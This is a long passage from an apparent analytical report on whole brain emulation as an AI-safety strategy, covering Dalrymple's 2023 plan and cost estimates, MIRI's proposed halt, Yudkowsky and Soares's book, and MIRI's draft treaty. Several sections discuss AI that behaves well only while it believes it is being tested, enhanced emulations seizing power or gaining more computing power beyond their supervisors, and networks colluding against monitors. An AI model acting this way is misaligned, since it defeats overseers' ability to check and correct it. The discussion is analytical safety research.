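Dalrymple thought the plan was most likely to fail at barcoding the membrane proteins. He gave these proteins about a 70 per cent chance of being a blocker, against 30 per cent for glia, which researchers might have to understand before an emulated mind would function. Thiergart noted that glia can affect how strongly synapses act and how fast neurons conduct signals, so the argument from reaction times may not rule them out. Sandberg guessed that glia do a lot of computation, but slowly, so they would burden memory more than processing.

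Sandberg was more worried about the research process. If a model of an organoid disagrees with the recording, the fault could be in the simulation, the scan or the recording, or the brain could be using a mechanism nobody has thought to measure. AI assistants could speed up checking the first three, but identifying a missing mechanism takes a deep understanding of the field. Sandberg feared that researchers would instead keep adjusting parameters until a bad model fitted the data. Dalrymple shared the concern and thought organoids would allow enough quick experiments to prevent this.

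Thiergart doubted that researchers could start with the smallest piece of brain and work up. Some processes may run across the whole brain, and a slice without its usual inputs may not behave as it would in place. Attempts to emulate the worm had already taken over ten years, longer than experts predicted, though with little money and few people. Sandberg said that almost any neural system with feedback will produce rhythmic firing, so seeing the right rhythm in a model proves little unless behaviour depends on it.

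Resolving one of these worries would not help much with the others. Better chemistry might fix the barcodes, for example, but researchers still would not know what they had failed to measure.

### Counting the microscopes

When jacobjacob asked for the arithmetic behind the cost, Dalrymple worked it out during the conversation. The human central nervous system takes up about 1,400 cubic centimetres, or 1.9 cubic metres after elevenfold expansion. He compared light-sheet microscopes, which illuminate a thin layer of tissue at a time, with X-ray beamlines at a synchrotron:

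| | Light-sheet microscopes | Synchrotron beamlines |
|---|---|---|
| Time per cubic millimetre of expanded tissue | About 28 hours | About 1 minute |
| Total instrument time | 6 million years | 3,000 years |
| Instruments needed to finish in ten years | 600,000 | 300 |
| Price of each instrument | $200,000 | $10 million |
| Total for instruments | $120 billion | $3 billion |

The synchrotron figures depend on engineers making the beamlines ten times faster than in 2023. Without that improvement, the cost would be about $30 billion. Either way, the cost is far above that of running a single beamline for a year, which Collins had suggested at the workshop. Dalrymple thought Collins had been optimistic about combining several improvements and had allowed for too little expansion. Collins replied in the comments that he had since produced estimates for elevenfold expansion.

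The synchrotron is cheaper but can distinguish very few labels, so it would show the size of a synapse but not its mix of receptors. That would be enough if researchers could predict the receptors from a neuron's shape and location. The neuroscientist Sebastian Seung has similarly proposed that the brain has a few hundred cell types and that a cell's shape reveals its type. Dalrymple thought this unlikely, because he believes memories depend on the relative densities of receptors at particular synapses. To test whether receptors can be predicted this way, researchers would have to barcode samples from every brain area, even if they chose the synchrotron. If the predictions worked, they could skip barcoding the rest of the brain.

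The speakers estimated that 600,000 microscopes, at one per square metre, would need more floor space than Tesla's Nevada factory. Dalrymple suggested spreading them over 10 to 100 sites in several countries. Sandberg hoped that mass production would lower the price. If the price falls by a fifth each time the number built doubles, the last microscopes will cost about 1.4 per cent as much as the first. But companies already make the $200,000 microscopes, so some of that reduction has presumably happened.

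If a long halt to AI allowed the project to take 40 years instead of ten, the six million years of microscope time would require 150,000 microscopes, costing $30 billion. Total salary costs would rise with the length of the project and worn-out instruments would need replacing, so the saving would be smaller than these figures suggest. Still, much of the cost comes from trying to finish before AI arrives.

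Asked what he would do in his first week with $1 billion, Dalrymple said he would start separate teams on the two kinds of barcoding, a beamline for brain imaging, more varied organoids and the machine-learning problem. He would also finish the worm emulation and design robotic assembly lines for microscopes. He mentioned neural dust again, as a long shot.

### Running alignment researchers faster

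The plan did not rely on a moratorium. In the introduction to the dialogue, jacobjacob wrote that "uploading seems to offer a third way" besides slowing general AI progress or speeding up alignment research. Human alignment researchers would become software and run faster. The proposal resembled OpenAI's plan at the time to build an automated alignment researcher, except that a copied human might be easier to trust than a language model.

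Dalrymple took a ten-year timeline for AI as given and expected AI to help, so the plan did not depend on slow AI progress either, at least by the standards of 2023. He said that software for turning brain images into connectomes had been improving quickly since 2017, and that modelling a nervous system from its wiring would speed up next. Planning the manufacture of the microscopes and keeping them running would be the hardest to automate, because it requires something close to a superintelligence that can look after a fleet of robots. But even with this help, a project that takes 15 years would finish after an AI that arrives in ten, so the plan could do without a halt only if AI came later than its title implied or the work took considerably less time than jacobjacob's figure.

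Dalrymple also thought that any process he knew of would probably produce emulated people who could not learn or form new memories, because the software would not reproduce how synapses change. He said Yudkowsky thought this made them useless for reducing the risk from AI. Dalrymple was unsure, because they might be enough if "factored cognition" works, meaning that a group can solve a hard problem by splitting it into small pieces for workers who each remember nothing of the other pieces.

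A commenter objected that people can do many clever things without changing their synapses, but that GPT-4 could already do those about as well. The commenter added that GPT-4 could not work something out over days or weeks, and neither could an emulation without memory. In reply, jacobjacob asked about an International Mathematical Olympiad medallist scanned on the way into the exam. Such an emulation might well solve the problems. The commenter answered that the medallist had done most of the learning in the months beforehand, and that a frozen copy of the physicist Edward Witten would know a lot of string theory but could not write groundbreaking papers on it. This seems right to me as a description of research, and it means the plan would not supply the workers it was meant to unless somebody also works out how to make emulations learn.

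Another commenter doubted that alignment researchers just needed more time. This person guessed that an unenhanced group given a hundred years would choose a plausible-sounding solution that kills everyone. Emulation might still help by making the researchers smarter. Someone asked whether the guess assumed that the group would have to build AI after the hundred years. The question matters for any pause with a fixed end, because a group that could keep waiting would not have to act on its best guess.

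### Objections and replies

The longest criticism came from a commenter called jbash, who thought AI would arrive before emulation. Jbash argued that even 2040 was probably too late, because the computing power and knowledge of brains needed for emulation would let somebody build a faster competitor. The replies mostly addressed other points. One person suggested that emulated people could outpace AI, but they would still have to be ready in time.

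According to jbash, the world already had a completely effective safety strategy, which was not to build powerful AI, but was not going to adopt it universally. It is therefore unclear why the world would adopt whatever the emulated researchers proposed. This objection also applies to plans that include a halt. If governments can enforce a halt, they can probably act on good advice too, but then they may not need emulated people to give it.

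On computing, jbash estimated that one emulation would take 300,000 times the processing power of GPT-4, or about $30 billion of hardware. Most of that multiple came from assuming that a brain has 1,000 times as many synapses as GPT-4 has parameters. A reply put the ratio at 100 to 200, and jbash conceded being off by a factor of ten. The corrected figure is about 120,000 Nvidia A100 chips. An H100 is roughly three times as fast, so this is close to the upper estimate of 40,000 H100s in *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*. A later comment used the 2008 roadmap's figures to estimate that all the computing power then in the world could run fewer than 10,000 emulations as spiking networks, or at most one at the level of detailed electrophysiology.

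A commenter thought that working out which mathematical operations the brain performs and running those directly could save a lot of computing power, because dozens of neurons may be doing what a chip can do in one step. But jbash replied that nobody could make such changes safely without understanding the brain in great detail, and that each simplification would bring the result closer to a "biology-inspired nonhuman AGI". The two were partly arguing about different goals, since someone who only wants a capable machine can accept the simplifications.

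jacobjacob asked about skipping the anatomy and training a large network to predict neural activity, the shortcut that worried the LessWrong commenter of 2020. Thiergart thought this might be feasible with enough recordings, but worried that the network could match human thought on familiar inputs while working differently inside, and then behave unpredictably on unfamiliar ones. Dalrymple agreed, and said that with data on the physical causes of the activity, one can deduce what a brain will do instead of extrapolating from its past behaviour. His own plan only partly achieves this, since it would learn the rule h from organoids and extrapolate it to a whole brain.

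jbash wrote that anybody who agreed to a scan that destroys the brain would be "deeply atypical and potentially a dangerous fanatic". Others brought up astronauts, early pilots and mountaineers, and one person said they would probably volunteer if they were about to die of cancer. jbash answered that an astronaut expects to come home, and that the project would need people both willing and good at alignment research, which leaves a narrow pool. Terminally ill researchers seem the most promising candidates, though there may not be many of them.

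One commenter attacked the argument from reaction times, pointing out that some learning in the worm takes hours and happens in proteins inside the neuron, away from the synapses and membranes that Dalrymple wanted to scan. The commenter favored finishing the worm emulation before starting on larger brains. That is good advice under a moratorium, but with AI ten years away, there might not be time to follow it.

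### Since 2023

Schons reports that technicians can now use expansion microscopy to enlarge brain tissue twentyfold, and that this and two other advances could allow a full map of a mouse brain in about five years for $100 million. At the same price per neuron, a map of a human brain would cost over $100 billion, close to Dalrymple's figure for light-sheet microscopes. Greater expansion also increases the volume to be imaged, which is six times larger at twentyfold than at elevenfold.

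Barcoding has advanced further for tracing neurons than for identifying receptors. In 2025 the research organisation E11 Bio used viruses to give neurons in a mouse's hippocampus different combinations of proteins as barcodes, then expanded the tissue and read the barcodes over repeated rounds of labelling. The researchers imaged about a hundredth of a cubic millimetre with 23 labels, some of which marked synaptic proteins. The result is encouraging for serial barcoding, but the viruses have to act while the animal is alive, so a human volunteer would need gene delivery throughout the brain before death.

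A researcher quoted by MIT's McGovern Institute shares Dalrymple's view of connectomes and wants to supplement them with the chemical signature of each connection and recordings of whole animals as they behave.

Dalrymple had stopped working on emulation by the time of the dialogue. He wrote in the comments that even emulations that could learn would not save the world, which was part of why he was "not in fact pursuing uploading these days". He had gone to ARIA, a British government research agency, to run a programme that aims to let AI systems produce software and designs that come with mathematical proofs of safety. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes the programme as backed by £59 million.

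In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said every frontier model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. He cancelled a competition to fund specialised AI because he thought ordinary AI progress would soon provide much of what the competition was meant to produce. If the ten-year timeline of 2023 was too long, his emulation plan has even less chance of finishing first without a halt to AI development.

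Dalrymple handed over the programme in spring 2026, after almost three years (ARIA, *Term-limited by design*, 2026), and started his own alignment initiative. *Alignment with Awakening*, an interview on the Cognitive Revolution podcast, gives his estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe as 5 per cent, lower than before. In *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism*, he says he is tempted to return to a view he posted on LessWrong 14 years earlier, that he wasn't worried about AI because minds naturally tend to value something like sophistication. Someone who holds that view has little reason to spend $500 billion on developing human emulation first.

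## Soares and Yudkowsky: halt AI and pursue emulation instead

Unlike Dalrymple, who wanted emulation to be ready when AI arrived, Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky want researchers to stop building de novo AI and make people smarter instead, possibly by emulating them. Their proposal takes up only two footnotes in a strategy document from MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute.

### The 2024 strategy update

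Yudkowsky and two others founded MIRI in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that a more intelligent mind would be more moral. He dropped that assumption within about three years, and MIRI turned to alignment. In December 2020 Soares wrote that its latest research programme had "largely failed". In January 2024 MIRI announced in its *Mission and Strategy Update* that campaigning would probably take priority over research. Malo Bourgon, the new chief executive, wrote that the public and policymakers had been more receptive to warnings about extinction than the staff expected.

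MIRI wants the major governments to agree to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI until people understand such systems far better and can keep them away from malicious or careless users. If governments aren't willing to do that yet, MIRI would like them to build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical capacity to impose a halt later. Bourgon thought policy work "very unlikely to save us" but expected every other plan he knew of to do worse. *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, which followed in May, gave "Shut it Down" as the institute's objective.

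MIRI does not want the halt to last forever. In a footnote, Bourgon says it would be "an enormous tragedy" if humanity never developed superintelligence, and cites an essay by Soares for that view. But he thinks regulators may struggle to tell when it is safe to proceed. He credits Soares with the alternative of having researchers give up de novo AI and pursue human emulation or cognitive enhancement. Bourgon argues that the risks would be far lower, that success would be much easier to define, and that the world could still get many of the near-term benefits of aligned AI. He does not say how long this would take, what it would cost or who would run it.

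According to the next footnote, Soares and Yudkowsky both believe that humanity should not attempt alignment "at its current level of cognitive ability". They would first enhance people, "e.g., via uploading", and leave alignment to those enhanced people.

The footnotes contain most of Soares and Yudkowsky's joint argument, which is that governments should halt AI, scientists should produce enhanced minds, those minds should solve alignment, and somebody should then build superintelligence. Emulation is only one way of getting the enhanced minds. The plan is also more Soares and Yudkowsky's than MIRI's. Bourgon notes that people at MIRI disagree about how much hope to place in alignment research. Lisa Thiergart, who had discussed Dalrymple's plan with him a few months earlier, disagreed with MIRI's new priorities in her own footnote. She wanted MIRI to keep up its research, including work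 on how to regulate AI using measurable standards. If that work succeeded, officials could judge de novo AI directly, and Soares would have less reason to switch to emulation.

Commenters on LessWrong asked why MIRI wasn't investing heavily in emulation or gene editing. One person replied that it would probably make more sense for MIRI to encourage others to do such work than to do it itself.

### Is success easier to recognise?

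Bourgon's regulatory argument compares lifting a ban on de novo AI with recognising a successful emulation. Before lifting the ban, officials would have to be confident that a system will stay safe once it is more capable than anyone examining it. Good behaviour in tests would be weak evidence, because a capable system might behave well only while it believes somebody is testing it. To recognise a successful emulation, officials could start by checking whether it remembers the original person's life.

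That part of the argument seems right. Suppose that before the scan, a volunteer answers 100 four-option multiple-choice questions about private memories that appear in no written record, and a notary locks the answers away. A language model trained to imitate the volunteer from letters and diaries would get about 25 right by guessing, with less than one chance in a thousand of getting at least 40. An emulation with an ordinary memory should do far better. Officials could run this test without knowing any neuroscience.

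Character is much harder to check because there are no right answers to compare with. Bostrom worried that a copy might become useful before it was faithful enough to keep the original's values. Such a copy could pass the memory test but seem slightly more ambitious than the original, and officials would have to decide whether that was a defect or an effect of waking up in a computer. Comparing an enhanced emulation with the original would help even less, because the two are meant to differ. Officials would again have to judge a mind more capable than their own, which is what made de novo AI hard to regulate.

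Bourgon's claim that the risks are lower holds up better. If officials wrongly approve one unmodified emulation, running at human speed on hardware that somebody else controls, they have one troubled or untrustworthy person in a computer. They can stop the program and improve their tests, whereas Yudkowsky thinks that nobody will get a second try with superhuman AI. Even if emulations were no easier to judge, officials could learn from their mistakes, at least until someone sped up, copied or enhanced the emulations. A regulator could license each of those steps separately.

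For decades, inspectors would have to distinguish unfinished emulations from AI trained on brain recordings, and a clear test for finished emulations would not help them do that.

Officials would also eventually face the decision about de novo AI again, because MIRI wants superintelligence in the end. Emulated researchers would announce that they had solved alignment, and officials would have to decide whether to believe them. Governments often rely on experts, as when they accept an engineer's word that a bridge will stand, but they can also look at the engineer's previous bridges.

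### Does alignment need smarter people?

Soares and Yudkowsky's plan depends on alignment being too hard for people as they are now. One LessWrong commenter thought that people might solve it within ten years, perhaps much sooner. The commenter counted only 10 to 20 people who had tried original approaches, many of whom shared the same background assumptions. Physicists in the late nineteenth century spent decades looking for the ether because they all took absolute rest for granted, until Einstein made rapid progress by dropping that assumption. On this view, the field needs more independent thinkers, and its failure so far is little evidence of the limits of human intelligence.

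Wei Dai, who had argued for smarter researchers in 2011, was also unconvinced. Dai wrote that MIRI had been overconfident then about how quickly it could build safe AI, and was probably overconfident now about how hard alignment is. Dai put the chance of doom from failed alignment at about 50 per cent, and the chance of doom even if alignment succeeds at about 50 per cent too, counting as doom the loss of most of the future's potential value. The total risk is then

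0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75

Dai thought this was more than enough to justify a pause, but that the risk would fall only to 50 per cent if emulated researchers solved alignment and changed nothing else. One of Dai's worries is that humans aren't safe, since they are easily persuaded of strange beliefs and bad philosophy. An emulation would have the same weakness unless somebody knew how to remove it.

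Critics elsewhere on the forum have asked why someone with an IQ of 200 should be able to control a machine with an IQ of 2,000. The best answer is that the person would only have to design the machine with the right goals from the start, not control it. How much intelligence that design would take is still an open question. If it takes slightly more than the best researchers now have, embryo selection or gene editing might be enough, and emulation would be unnecessary.

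Commenters also disagreed about whether gene editing could raise human intelligence. One said it was unfeasible because thousands of genetic variants each have a tiny effect. Another replied that scientists already know enough variants to raise an embryo's IQ by about 30 points, though the gain in adults would probably be much smaller. An emulation that was able to learn could start work on the day it first ran, unlike a child born from such an embryo.

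### The halt Yudkowsky described

Yudkowsky had set out his terms for a halt in *TIME* in March 2023. He did not sign that month's open letter because he thought its demands were too modest. He wrote that reaching the AI of 2023 had taken more than 60 years, and that making superhuman AI safe could easily take at least half as long.

Yudkowsky wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on new large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. Governments would shut down every large cluster of GPUs (the chips used to train AI) and track all GPUs sold. They would also cap the computing power allowed in any training run and lower the cap as algorithms improved. If algorithms became twice as efficient each year, for example, the cap would have to fall about a thousandfold in a decade to keep AI at the same level. If a country outside the agreement built a GPU cluster, he wanted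 the members to be willing to destroy it by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war.

Yudkowsky added two notes to the version he shared online. In the first, dated 30 March, he defended being frank about the force behind any law or treaty. In the second, a day later, he denied having proposed nuclear strikes. He meant that the allies should be ready to bomb a data centre with conventional weapons even if its owner threatened nuclear retaliation. He cited Israel's 1981 attack on an unfinished Iraqi reactor as a precedent for striking a country over dangerous construction. He did not expect governments to adopt any of this. He did not mention in either note what would end the moratorium.

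Yudkowsky said more in an interview recorded the day after the article came out. He said that nobody would solve alignment in a few years and that he hoped human intelligence enhancement would work. The article had therefore suggested one possible exception to the ban, for AI trained only on biology problems, without internet text, and not to the point of talking or planning. He would have dropped the exception if it complicated the ban at all. Emulation came up as one of several "Hail Mary passes", or desperate long shots. Others included using brain scanners to train people out of rationalising, and releasing a billion polite chatbots on Twitter to spread sanity. He called emulating people and then upgrading them or running them faster "quite dangerous", though less lethal than AI.

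Software that traces neurons through brain images would probably qualify for the biology exception. A finished emulation would not, if the rules counted it as an AI at all, because it would talk and plan. A team of 100 emulations would need between one and four million H100 chips to run, by the 2026 memo's estimate, and the article would close any facility of that size. Governments would have to exempt at least one such facility, and whoever controlled it could use it for a forbidden training run. Chips that run emulations well but train language models poorly might reduce this danger, if engineers can design them.

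Emulation may also arrive too late to help with alignment. In Sandberg's model, only a quarter of the successful scenarios have produced an emulation by 2053, 30 years after the article. If alignment took ordinary researchers 30 years, they would probably finish before the first emulation. But Yudkowsky gave 30 years as a minimum, and he doubts that ordinary researchers should be trying at all.

### What forecasters expect

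Yudkowsky also runs a prediction market on Manifold, a site where people bet with play money. In *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome*, traders bet on what the reason will be if AI turns out well. An outcome counts as okay if it achieves at least a fifth of the best attainable future's value and existing humans don't die or suffer some other awful fate. In January 2024, the leading answer was that humanity coordinates to prevent powerful AI for long enough to develop "human intelligence augmentation, uploading, or some other pathway" out of its current vulnerability.

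That answer has since fallen to ninth place, at 3 per cent, with 593 traders taking part. The leading answer, at 19 per cent, is that something simple "just works", such as training an AI on human data and then rewarding it for being nice. Traders give 6 per cent to delaying AI until ordinary alignment work succeeds, twice what they give to waiting for enhanced minds.

The exact percentages mean little. In the same market, the halt-and-enhance answer stood at 7 per cent when there were 559 traders and 1.3 per cent when there were 585. One trader called the odds "insanely erratic", and another replied that they were very easy to move. Traders who bet on catastrophe also couldn't collect if they were right. The 3 per cent is the chance that halting and enhancement will be the reason things go well, if they do go well. If the chance of things going well is one in two, the chance of a good outcome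 by this route is only 1.5 per cent, and the share that depends on emulation is smaller still.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, where MIRI had also posted its update, asked whether someone trying to reduce AI risk should work on a halt or on emulation. The commenter compared the market's leading answer with a forecast of a 1 per cent chance that emulation would arrive before artificial general intelligence, and found it grim that the best hope seemed to be something that almost certainly wouldn't happen in time. This is a little too gloomy, because the market's answer also covers genetic and other enhancement, and because it assumes a halt while the forecast does not.

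Another commenter replied that emulation was many decades away, while extremely dangerous AI was probably only a few years away. The commenter favoured pausing AI, regulating it heavily and making it morally disreputable. Later forecasts also suggest that AI will come first. In July 2026 the median forecast on Metaculus, the main public forecasting site, put the first general AI in November 2030, 34 years before Sandberg's median date for emulation.

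The commenter who raised the question accepted that a halt might matter more, but thought work on emulation should begin before one was in place. Researchers trained beforehand could use the whole halt, which would matter if it turned out to be short or fragile. If the halt lasts 20 years and building up the field takes eight, a late start leaves only 12 productive years. If the halt is indefinite, a late start only delays emulation. The argument has some force, since so few people work on emulation now, but it favours starting early only if the early work doesn't also help AI developers before the halt begins.

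### An emulated person raised to superintelligence

Other participants questioned whether emulation would be safe. One argued that people are relatively safe now only because no individual is vastly more powerful than the rest. Even the kindest person, if made superintelligent and run for millions of subjective years, might accidentally destroy humanity with a physics experiment or decide that everyone would be better off in a hive mind.

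To see how demanding this is, suppose that such a person has the same small chance p of causing a catastrophe in every subjective year. The chance of getting through N years without one is

(1 − p)^N

For this probability to reach 50 per cent over a million years, p must be below about one in 1.4 million, and no human institution has a record that could support a claim that p is that low.

Somebody replied that a vastly more capable mind should also be much better at foreseeing and avoiding disasters, so p would fall over time. If the risk were 1 per cent in the first thousand years and halved in each thousand years after that, the total would stay below 2 per cent however long the emulation ran. If the emulation ran a thousand times faster than a human brain, half of that risk would come in the first calendar year, when its supervisors had the least experience. The disagreement is therefore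 about whether the emulation's judgement would improve faster than its power grew. The critic doubted it would, because even the most intelligent and rational people are famous for making mistakes.

The commenter who had asked about priorities suggested emulating many people with varied values and enhancing all the emulations slowly, so that none got far ahead. The critic answered that the emulations would be smarter than their supervisors and might find more computing power to speed themselves up. Both ranked a moratorium first, emulation second and superintelligence made by machine learning third. The critic preferred the moratorium by a much wider margin, expecting emulation to gain perhaps a few years. The critic wanted the moratorium to last until there was a global consensus to proceed and the public had accepted the remaining risk.

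Someone pointed out that if an enhanced human is too dangerous, then alignment looks hopeless too, and a temporary pause only postpones the disaster. That is a serious problem for anyone who wants a pause but rejects every way of ending it. One participant was content with that and proposed that people accept their limits and stop pursuing such technologies. Another thought this went too far, since a ban on advanced AI would still allow progress on longevity, space settlement and much else.

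A LessWrong commenter worried that whoever owned the server would have absolute power over the emulations running on it, and could torture them for subjective years in a few minutes. Encryption might protect them, but it would slow them down, and the commenter expected owners to prefer cheap, central server farms that leaked data as often as today's companies do. The commenter therefore favoured biological enhancement. The owner's power matters to the rest of humanity too, because governments have less reason to trust what emulated researchers report about alignment if their employer can edit, delete or threaten them.

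### Minds nobody can analyse

In *TIME* Yudkowsky complained that AI systems consist of "giant inscrutable arrays of fractional numbers". An emulated brain would fit that description too. A critic of his on LessWrong argued that the real disagreement is over how far anyone can trust a complex system without being able to take it apart and understand it. If nobody can trust a superintelligence without that understanding, the same applies to emulated or biologically enhanced people. Anyone who fears a machine smarter than humans should also fear people with IQs above 300 and an ordinary desire for status.

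A commenter under MIRI's update went further and asked why anyone would start with a human. The commenter argued that enhanced emulations would need committees and error checks to stop one of them from seizing power, and that engineers could build such checks around any kind of network. They could have one network propose an answer and others inspect it for sabotage, with no way for the networks to collude. A brain would be harder to divide this way because its parts are so interconnected.

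Somebody replied that an emulation that behaves like a human is aligned by definition. The commenter pointed out that this doesn't follow, because the copy may contain errors, its owners may patch it to improve performance, and it may live through thousands of subjective years.

A better reply to the objection is that a language model may produce kind answers through processes that have nothing to do with kindness, so it may have no kindness to preserve as it gets smarter. Many people care about others, and they should go on caring if nobody changes their brains too radically. Yudkowsky made much the same point in the 2023 interview, saying that enhancing people starts from minds very like our own, many of which already have the qualities we want, whereas he thinks a language model is more like an actor who can play anyone.

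This is a good reason to trust an emulation more than an AI that scores equally well on tests. But it depends on long experience of humans, which applies less as the changes get larger. Yudkowsky himself made this point about a hypothetical programme to breed nicer people, warning that if they were pushed beyond any niceness that has existed before, "weird stuff will happen to those people".

Soares and Yudkowsky can't avoid the problem by leaving emulations unenhanced, because they doubt that people with today's abilities should attempt alignment. Technicians could enhance the emulations in small steps, keep a saved copy from before each change, and ask that earlier self whether it approves of the later one. But the later self would be slightly cleverer and might know what the earlier one wanted to hear.

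## If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: shutdown first, smarter humans after

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares made their case for a halt to a general audience in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, so governments must stop companies from building it. They mention making humans smarter in chapter 13 and develop the idea in an online supplement. MIRI's 2024 footnotes had given uploading as the example of enhancement, but the supplement's two main entries on augmentation don't mention emulation. In those entries, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine "genetically engineered" researchers.

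Yudkowsky and Soares don't explain the change. They say that several biotech researchers have told them about promising near-term ways to raise human intelligence, and few neuroscientists would call emulation a near-term prospect. They haven't ruled out emulation, since they want humanity to explore several routes that don't involve AI.

### Telling a real solution from a false one

In the supplement entry *Why would making humans smarter help?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that alignment looks solvable in principle, but that today's researchers are nowhere near solving it and wouldn't know if they had. They compare the field to alchemy. Alchemists were reliably fooled into believing they could turn lead into gold, even though that belief ought to feel different from knowing how, as nuclear physicists now do. Scientists usually survive such mistakes and learn from them, but Yudkowsky and Soares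 expect no second try with superintelligence.

Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of every 1,000 alignment proposals would work, and that researchers accept nine in ten of the good ones and one in ten of the bad ones. They would accept 9 good proposals and 99 bad ones, so an accepted proposal would have about an 8 per cent chance of working. If smarter researchers accepted only one in 1,000 of the bad ones, that chance would rise to about 90 per cent, even if they were no better at recognising good ones.

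Ordinary researchers could do almost as well by checking one another's proposals, but only if they make different mistakes. If three of them judged each proposal independently and all three had to accept it, a proposal that passed would have an 88 per cent chance of working. Alchemists also had colleagues, but they were fooled too. The case for augmentation is therefore strongest if everyone in the field shares the same blind spots.

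Yudkowsky and Soares cite Einstein as evidence that people can do better. He worked out general relativity from little data, long before satellite clocks could confirm it. They think people one or two steps beyond Einstein or von Neumann might notice when they were rationalising, and might stop expecting clever-sounding ideas to work when they don't. But Einstein also spent his last decades on a unified field theory that failed, so great intelligence doesn't guarantee the judgement the plan needs. Nobody knows whether slightly greater intelligence would guarantee it.

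Many AI researchers favour having AI solve alignment instead. Yudkowsky and Soares object that an AI capable of solving a problem that defeats the best humans would already be dangerous, and that nobody could check its answer. Ordinary officials couldn't check an augmented researcher's answer either, so the case for augmentation depends heavily on whether they have more reason to trust the researcher than the AI.

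### Why they would trust augmented people

Yudkowsky and Soares see promise in making humans smarter because humans come "pre-aligned". Yudkowsky had argued in 2023 that modestly smarter people would start with ordinary human motives. Augmented researchers would only have to become clever enough to design a safe superintelligence, without becoming one themselves. Some commenters discussing enhanced emulations had feared that the emulations wouldn't stay sane while becoming superintelligent.

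They admit that a small group with this much responsibility might try to seize power. They expect the problem to be manageable if the people are visibly altruistic to begin with, their intelligence rises slowly, and they work in a well-designed institution.

Those conditions fit some kinds of augmentation much better than others. Nobody can tell whether an embryo will grow up to be altruistic, and editing its genes makes the whole change at once. An institution could wait for the children to grow up and hire only the kind ones, but it couldn't control what the rest did with their abilities. Enhancing adults would allow selection first and gradual change afterwards, but nobody knows how to do it. Emulation would also allow both, since technicians could scan someone with a long record of decency and make small changes to the copy. But a mistake about one person's character would do less damage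 with genetic enhancement than with emulation, because a genetically enhanced person can't be copied a thousand times overnight or run at a hundred times normal speed.

### Why the halt has to come first

Yudkowsky and Soares currently find augmentation the most promising option for the period after a shutdown, but they call it very uncertain and ask mainly for more investment in it. They also say that it can't replace the shutdown, and that making humans smarter than Einstein is no plan for surviving 2028 or 2032. Even a large group of augmented researchers might need years or decades to solve alignment, and they couldn't do it under the pressure of an arms race.

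They also don't think augmented people could keep up with AI. *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?* compares the attempt to building a cyborg horse in 1908 to race the Model T. Such a horse may be possible in principle, but cars would come first even if the horse's builders had a twenty-year start. They don't think brain-computer interfaces would change this, because screens already deliver information to the brain quickly. An implant that did better would have to connect new knowledge to a person's existing beliefs and skills, and scientists are far from understanding the "data format" in which the brain stores them.

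Progress in understanding that data format could itself be dangerous. In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares ask whether a partial understanding of it might inspire AI researchers before biologists could finish the work. Bostrom has a similar worry about neuromorphic AI, and the forum post *a case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* applies it to partly finished emulations. The concern applies much more to emulation and brain implants than to gene editing, because someone can find the genetic variants associated with intelligence without learning how a brain stores a belief.

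People who dislike human enhancement can still support the halt. Yudkowsky and Soares want everyone to cooperate on shutting down frontier AI and to argue later about whether augmentation should be illegal or subsidised. This makes sense as a way to build a coalition, but the coalition might halt AI without agreeing on how the halt will end.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't set a length for the halt. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, they note that the world has managed nuclear weapons for eighty years and say that another eighty before superintelligence "might well be enough". A halt that began in 2026 would then last until 2106, long enough for three generations of genetically enhanced children to become researchers, at twenty-five years each. It would also end 42 years after Sandberg's median date for emulation, which leaves ample time for that approach, though Yudkowsky and Soares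 no longer propose it.

Maintaining a halt for that long would require force, or at least the threat of it. Yudkowsky and Soares expect countries to comply once their leaders understand that building superintelligence is suicide, and say that military action may be necessary against any that don't. They concede that a leader who saw a 95 per cent chance of wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone might gamble. Even someone who understands the danger might accept such a risk. Bostrom understands it well and still thinks a considerable risk can be worth taking for the sake of people now alive.

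Others doubt that governments would agree to these proposals. According to *More Was Possible*, a review in the magazine Asterisk, more mainstream AI safety organisations think the position means rejecting useful work in favour of policies that are impossible to implement and would wreck the world economy.

### MIRI's draft agreement

In November 2025 MIRI's governance team published a detailed proposal for such a halt, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It contains fifteen draft articles for a coalition led by the United States and China. The two countries would form an executive council, and either could veto any decision. A technical body under them would send inspectors, track chips and update the rules.

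The draft limits training by the number of arithmetic operations a training run uses:

| What a developer wants to do | Rule |
|---|---|
| Train a model with up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| Train a model with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Inspectors from both countries must approve and may monitor |
| Train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Retrain an existing model with more than 10²³ operations | Banned |
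| Keep chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s | Only in monitored facilities |

The upper limit is about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Sixteen H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need two years to reach it. People could keep using existing AI models, so the draft is less strict than Yudkowsky's 2023 demand that governments shut down every large cluster.

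Limits on computing would not be enough alone. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given level of ability each year to a third of the previous year's number, so ordinary home computers might eventually be powerful enough for dangerous AI. The draft therefore restricts research on more capable general AI and on more efficient AI chips. It allows sanctions against violators and, as a last resort, cyberattacks or military strikes on their AI facilities.

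The agreement has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once alignment researchers have a years-long record of success and experts agree on methods that would work for superintelligence. They would also want strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored project to build the superintelligence. Their suggested criteria don't include smarter researchers, so the coalition could use augmentation to meet the conditions but wouldn't have to.

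### Where emulation would stand

None of the draft agreement's fifteen articles mentions emulation or neuroscience. Most neuroscience would remain legal, because the draft restricts only research that would materially advance superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. The draft expressly permits work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis and scientific discovery. For example, a laboratory mapping a mouse's brain to study disease could continue.

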